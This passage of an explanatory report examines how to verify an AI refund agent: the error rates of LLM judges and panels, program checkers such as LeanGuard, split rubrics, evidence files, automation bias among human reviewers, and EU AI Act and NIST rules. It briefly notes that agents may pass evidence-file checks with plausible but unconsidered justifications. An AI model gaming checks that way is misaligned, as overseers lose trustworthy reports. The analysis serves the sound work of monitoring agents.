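Even a software update can make a judge's measured error rates out of date. Two months after the first test, Mohammadi reran the reply-only judge with the same model but a newer version of the program that runs it. The judge's recall on the hidden faults fell from 34–76% to 20–26%, and its false alarms on the 100 clean runs fell from 33 to 23. A company that kept using the old 33% false-alarm rate in the formula would have underestimated its agent's failures.

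### More judges, the same mistakes

A majority vote among several judges reduces errors only if the judges tend to err on different runs. If three judges each err on 10% of runs, independently of one another, the vote will be wrong on only 2.8%. If they all err on the same runs, the vote will be wrong on 10%, so using three judges will triple the cost without improving accuracy.

Real panels are closer to the second case. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The right answer was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli then calculated how many independent judges the panel was worth:

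n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ̄)

Here k is the number of judges, and φ̄ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. With k = 9 and φ̄ = 0.391, the result is 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation cannot raise the result above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of the 1,000 items, and its best member was right on 71.8%. Nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 items, which would be expected to happen less than once if their errors were independent. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time. On two similar sets of questions, the best single judge beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points.

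The sentences were often ambiguous, and the 100 people often disagreed about them too, so the accuracy figures are weak evidence of how well the models would judge refunds. But the judges' lack of independence also appeared in a test where they chose the better of two chatbot answers. In that test, the nine judges provided as much information as two independent judges would.

Work from 2025 suggests that language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that when two models both got a question wrong on one leaderboard, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, and so did more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reached a similar conclusion from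 more than 130 models. According to The Decoder's *Language models tend to favor other LLMs that make mistakes similar to their own*, models' errors grow more alike as the models become more capable. If so, a judge is most likely to overlook the mistakes it would make itself, and better models alone will not fix this.

Newer models also make the same errors as one another. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) looked at cases where Jev, a model that returns a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text, was confident and wrong. A panel of three stronger language models gave the same wrong answer in 82 of 83 such cases, and no panel was clearly better than its best member. Some of these shared errors could be mistakes in the human labels, since good judges would likely agree with one another when the label is wrong.

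Votes can still be useful for choosing whether to accept more failed runs or reject more successful ones. Wang, Gu and colleagues ran GPT-5 mini with six judging methods on the phone tasks. When they accepted runs with at least three votes, 90% of the accepted runs were real successes, and the panel accepted 93% of all successes. Requiring five votes raised the first figure to 95% but lowered the second to 67%. For invented promises, Mohammadi found that taking a majority vote of three samples from the same judge tripled the cost without a measurable gain, because in 32 of 42 misses none of the samples had flagged the run.

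Human labels therefore remain necessary, and Florian Dorner, Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (2025) that there is a limit to how many a judge can replace. As Kohli summarises the result, if a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting the judge's bias can reduce the correctly labelled data needed by more than half. Suppose the shop would need people to label 400 conversations to estimate its agent's failure rate precisely enough. With a judge no better than the agent, they would still have to label at least 200, even if the judge evaluated a million more.

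## How should checkers, judges and people share the work?

If the shop has to pay people to label conversations anyway, it can choose which cases they see and leave the rest to programs and judges. A few studies have given a program and a language model the same task, and their results suggest what each misses.

### When a program and a judge disagree

Sankar and colleagues checked LeanGuard's τ²-bench runs in two ways. A program compared the calls with the formal rules, and an LLM judge, Qwen3.8-27B, looked for calls that broke the benchmark's written policy. The judge flagged 9.7% of the unguarded runs. With LeanGuard, it flagged 5.6% of runs when LeanGuard refused calls without explaining why, and 6.5% (88 runs) when it gave an explanation. LeanGuard had approved every call in those 88 runs, so each flag was a disagreement between the program and the judge.

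The 88 runs contained 97 disputed calls. Sankar and colleagues sorted them by subject, and the last column gives the most likely explanation for each group.

| What the judge objected to | Calls | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The customer had not agreed, although LeanGuard had a record that she had | 38 | Either could be wrong, and some of the records were faulty |
| The action broke a rule that depends on facts the judge could not see | 22 | The judge was wrong |
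| The agent handled the customer's requests in the wrong order | 14 | The judge was wrong, because the written policy has no rule about this |
| The agent transferred the customer to a human colleague | 11 | The judge may have been right, because the formal rules don't cover transfers |
| The customer had not agreed to an action for which LeanGuard requires no confirmation | 7 | The judge may have been right |
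| Other | 5 | Unclear |

Many of the missing facts concerned roaming. In 18 cases, the agent switched on roaming for a phone line that was abroad. LeanGuard had the line's location from the simulator, but the judge did not.

The disputes about consent are harder to settle because both the consent records and the judge's opinions came from language models. One model produced the records by simulating a confirmation screen, and the judge relied on the conversation. One faulty record left out the customer's price limit. A real "confirm" button would prevent most of these disputes.

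About 36 of the judge's 97 objections look unfounded, and up to 18 point to rules that nobody had formalised. An engineer could reduce both numbers by giving the judge the missing facts and writing a rule about transfers. The judge was also one of the models under test, so it graded some of its own runs.

The same tests included ToolSafe, in which a guard model reviews each proposed call. ToolSafe lowered the share of runs with an executed violation from 2.0% to 1.6%, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.39). LeanGuard lowered the share to zero, as expected, because its own rules define what counts as a violation.

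Nguyen's *VerAct* reports a larger gap. In its design, a language model proposes each action and a symbolic checker decides whether it is safe. Over 28,080 episodes with four models, the agents succeeded 80.1% of the time and never violated a constraint. When language models did the checking, performance fell by 41%, mainly because they made mistakes about time (62.9%) or arithmetic (33.5%). Guardrails based on generated code achieved only 15.4% success, so using a program as the checker may not help much if a model has to write the program first.

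Nguyen's examples of constraints are limits on medication, financial thresholds and steps that must happen before others. Programs are good at checking such rules, so the result doesn't show that a program would do better at spotting a misleading reply.

### Combining them in one check

A developer can also use both within a single check. Three designs do this, and they differ in how much of the program's guarantee they preserve.

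#### Reconstructing the database

Building a realistic test environment takes a lot of work. AppWorld's developers spent 14 months on theirs and wrote about 100,000 lines of code. Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward*, describe a cheaper method developed at PayPal, which replaces the database with a language model's account of it. For a refund, it would work like this:

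1. An engineer writes a scenario. It contains the customer's goal, the facts she knows, the starting records, the records expected at the end and the expected behaviour of the agent.
2. Language models play the customer and the shop's tools while the agent works.
3. After each tool call, another model rereads the whole trace and writes down what the database would now contain. A lookup changes nothing, and a refund changes the order only if the tool reported success.
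4. An LLM judge compares the final reconstruction and the agent's messages with the scenario. It decides whether the agent completed the task and, if not, whether the customer or the agent was at fault.

The conditions for success are fixed and anyone can read them, but models do everything else, so this approach lacks *τ-bench*'s guarantee that the same final records always get the same verdict. Chuang and colleagues call the reward "verifiable" because people can audit the conditions and the reconstruction, which is a looser use of the word than "computed by a program".

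The reconstruction was right for 92% of 50 tool calls that people checked. Chuang and colleagues say that the judge agreed with people more than 90% of the time, but a stricter measure gives a lower figure. Two experts and the judge all gave the same verdict on whether the agent had completed the task in only 82.7% of conversations. (The sample was supposedly 50 conversations, but 82.7% of 50 is not a whole number, so the true size is uncertain.)

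Using Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge lowered the scores of all five agents tested by 5 to 12 percentage points but didn't change their ranking. The method therefore seems better for comparing agents than for estimating how often one of them fails.

The reconstruction also depends on what the tools report. If a payment service returns "refund accepted" and then doesn't pay, the reconstruction will still show a refund. A shop that has real order records should read those instead, and use the reconstruction for tools it hasn't built yet.

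#### Evidence files

Some requirements have no precise definition. Niko Matsakis (2026), in *'Trust but verify'; or, 'the correctness ratchet'*, gives the example of a warning that must appear "in a prominent fashion" on every relevant form. An agent can judge whether a warning is prominent, but a program can't check that judgement. Matsakis has the agent record its reasons so that a program can at least check what they were based on:

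1. The team writes the requirement in the project's documentation.
2. The agent writes an evidence file. It explains why the code meets the requirement and lists the functions and tests that the agent relied on.
3. Whenever somebody changes the project, a program checks that every requirement has an evidence file, that the file lists the code and tests labelled with that requirement, and that none of them has changed since.
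4. If something has changed, the check fails and the agent has to reconsider its reasoning.
5. Other agents reread the reasoning later, even if nothing has changed, and look for mistakes.

The shop could use this for its refund messages. Suppose an agent concludes that the standard message doesn't mislead customers about the 30-day limit, and lists the message and the returns policy as its evidence. If the shop later shortens the limit to 14 days, the check fails until the agent reviews the message again.

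The program guarantees that every requirement has a written justification and that no justification relies on an outdated file, but not that any justification is right. An agent could pass the check by writing a plausible paragraph without much thought, and Matsakis himself warns that agents tend to take shortcuts. He expects later reviews to catch more errors as models improve. That seems likely, but a reviewing model may share the first model's blind spots, just as the nine judges on Kohli's panel shared blind spots.

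#### Split rubrics

A split rubric gives each requirement to whichever checker can handle it:

1. Someone lists everything the agent's work must satisfy.
2. Programs check the items with exact rules, such as the refund amount. If any of them fails, the work fails and nobody consults the judge.
3. The judge receives the remaining items, along with the facts that the programs used.
4. The work passes only if the judge accepts those items too.

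If g₁ to gₙ are the programs' verdicts and J is the judge's, the rule is

pass ⇔ g₁ ∧ g₂ ∧ … ∧ gₙ ∧ J

Each program can veto a reply, so its guarantee holds whatever the judge decides. The judge can't approve a refund of the wrong amount, however persuasive the reply is. Adding up points instead would lose this guarantee. Under the earlier six-point rubric for a late parcel, a reply that offered ten times the permitted compensation could still earn four points.

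*VReAct* (2026) describes an agent that splits the work this way. Each of its verifiers runs a program first and then, optionally, an LLM judge. In a pilot with ten questions, the programs made eight of the nine corrections, at no extra cost. The version with verifiers but no planner answered eight questions and declined the other two, while two versions without verifiers answered none because they ran out of steps or tokens. The pilot had only 47 runs and measured whether the agent finished, so it gives little evidence of whether the answers were right.

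*FormalJudge* (2026) divides the work differently. A language model answers small factual questions about a run, and a solver combines the answers. For a refund, the model might report when the parcel arrived and whether the customer confirmed, and the solver would work out whether the policy allowed the payment. On three benchmarks, this method did 16.6% better on average than LLM judges. The solver handles the arithmetic and logic, where Nguyen's models made mistakes, but a false answer from the model can still lead to a wrong verdict.

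### Who should check each part of a refund

Mistakes in actions that change something do the most damage. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared successful and failed runs on *τ-bench* and found that each additional such mistake cut the odds of success by up to 92% on airline tasks and 96% on retail tasks. For an agent with an 80% chance of success, or odds of 4 to 1, a 92% cut leaves odds of 0.32 to 1, or a 24% chance. A strong effect is expected because the benchmark scores the final database, but a shop also needs its final records to be correct.

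Three properties of a requirement help to decide who should check it. If the rule is clear, a program can apply it. If the shop can't undo a mistake, the check has to come before the action. If a mistake is expensive, it may be worth paying a person to look as well. Here is one way to divide up the refund:

| Requirement | Is the rule clear? | Can the shop undo a mistake? | Cost of a mistake | Who checks |
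|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent identifies the customer before opening her order | Yes | No, a stranger has seen her details | High | Program, before the call |
| The order arrived within 30 days | Yes | Only if she returns the money | Up to the price of the order | Program, before the call |
| Total refunds stay within the amount paid | Yes | Only if she returns the money | Up to the price of the order | Program, before the call |
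| The customer agreed to this refund | Yes, if she presses a button | Partly | Moderate | Program, using the button's record |
| A refund that timed out is not paid twice | Yes | Only if she returns the money | Up to the price of the order | Program blocks unsafe retries, and a person contacts the payment service if the outcome stays unknown |
| Amounts and dates in the reply match the records | Yes | Usually, with a correction | Moderate | Program, before sending |
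| The reply doesn't mislead her | No | Partly, but the shop may have to honour what it said | Moderate to high | Judge, before sending, and a person for flagged replies |
| The reply is polite | No | Yes, with an apology | Low | Judge, on a sample |
| A refund above 1,000 dollars is justified | Partly | Only if she returns the money | High | Program first, then a person |
| A customer who was in hospital on day 30 deserves an exception | No | Only if she returns the money | Up to the price of the order | Person |

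The judge can delay a reply but can't authorise a payment. If it wrongly flags a reply, a member of staff spends a minute reading it. At realistic fault rates, most flags may be wrong, so the shop should measure the judge's false-alarm rate before using it on every reply.

In the studies that Dantas and colleagues surveyed, no way of representing an agent's plan allowed both a complete check in advance and open-ended planning. A fixed payment procedure with free conversation around it also avoids this problem, because the shop can prove things about the steps that lead to a payment if the agent can't improvise them.

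Whether to involve a person is partly a question of money. Let p be the chance that a request is wrong even though the program allowed it, d the share of wrong requests that the reviewer catches, L the loss that the shop can't recover, and c the cost of the review. A review pays for itself if

p · d · L > c

Suppose 1% of requests are wrong, the reviewer catches 70% of those, and a review costs one dollar. For an 80-dollar refund, a review saves 0.01 × 0.7 × 80 = 0.56 dollars on average, less than it costs. For a 2,000-dollar refund, it saves 14 dollars. If the reviewer catches only 5% of wrong requests, the average saving on the 2,000-dollar refund drops to one dollar, which is no more than the review costs, so the review isn't worth doing.

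### How well do people review requests?

The value of d may be lower than most managers would like. People tend to rely too much on what a machine recommends, which psychologists call automation bias. It leads to two kinds of error. A clerk might approve a bad refund because the software recommended it, or miss a problem because the software raised no alarm.

*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a forum post that summarises older research, links both errors to limited attention. It also cites work by Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka suggesting that a more accurate system can make the bias worse. This is a problem for a shop with a good agent, because a clerk who approves everything without reading it will nearly always be right.

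According to the same post, Ben Green reviewed policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and found that the evidence doesn't support those policies. The post also mentions Madeleine Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which a person takes the blame for a system they barely control.

Most of this research concerns older automation, such as cockpit alarms and risk scores, which differs from an agent's request. Mistakes in a request should be easier to find because a clerk can open the order and compare the amounts, but a convincing explanation from the agent may obscure them.

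The shop can test its reviewers the way Mohammadi tested judges, by mixing in requests with known faults and counting how many they reject. If a clerk approves a planted request to refund an order that arrived three months ago, the shop should probably send her fewer requests or show her the delivery date next to the button.

Approvals can also go out of date. Under Sankar and colleagues' rules for DTap, LeanGuard's single-use confirmations expire after ten minutes, and actions that publish content or place orders also need a second party to review the exact content. The guard can prove that this approval exists, but not that the reviewer read the content.

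### What laws and standards require

None of the main rules for AI agents requires a formal proof. The closest legal requirements are record-keeping (Article 12) and human oversight (Article 14) in the European Union's AI Act, and both apply only to systems the Act classifies as high-risk.

Under Article 12, such a system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, the log must also record who verified each result. The article doesn't list required fields for other systems, so a log could comply and still lack the approvals and timestamps that a program needs to check the order of an agent's steps.

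Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* adds that the overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, detect anomalies and stay aware of automation bias. Awareness alone may not prevent this bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act focuses on providers and doesn't adequately address two causes of the bias: the design of the system and the setting in which people use it.

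Neither article applies yet. An amending law, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed both to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to August 2, 2028 for those built into regulated products. One reason was that the technical standards were late. Only one has appeared so far, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. Companies that follow the published standards are presumed to comply with the corresponding requirements, so the missing standards could still determine how detailed a log has to be.

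The shop's refund agent is probably not high-risk. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the stand-alone category covers fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services. An agent that screened the shop's job applicants could well fall under it. The postponement doesn't cover the transparency rules for systems that deal directly with people, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a notice from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The refund agent's provider must therefore already make sure customers know they are dealing with an AI system.

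In the United States, NIST has started to work on agents but has imposed no duties on the companies that use them. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from February 2026, proposes a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents. Its questions for industry include how to prevent prompt injection and how to keep someone accountable when a person has approved an agent's action (summarised in Hogan Lovells, *Shaping the future of AI security*). Better standards for an agent's identity and permissions might have prevented the PocketOS deletion, where one token gave access to a whole account. NIST also launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, which covers identity, security and how agents work with other systems (SiliconANGLE, *NIST launches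 AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production*, 2026).

Payment companies need to know whether a customer authorised what her agent bought. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, records this authorisation in mandates, which the customer signs with a cryptographic key. If she is present for the purchase, she signs the exact basket and price. Otherwise, she signs her limits in advance, such as one pair of running shoes for at most 120 dollars.

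A program can then check the signature and compare the purchase with the limits. Passing these checks is stronger evidence of consent than a model's reading of a conversation. But a valid signature, like the courier's signed record, doesn't guarantee a good result, since the shoes may still be the wrong size.
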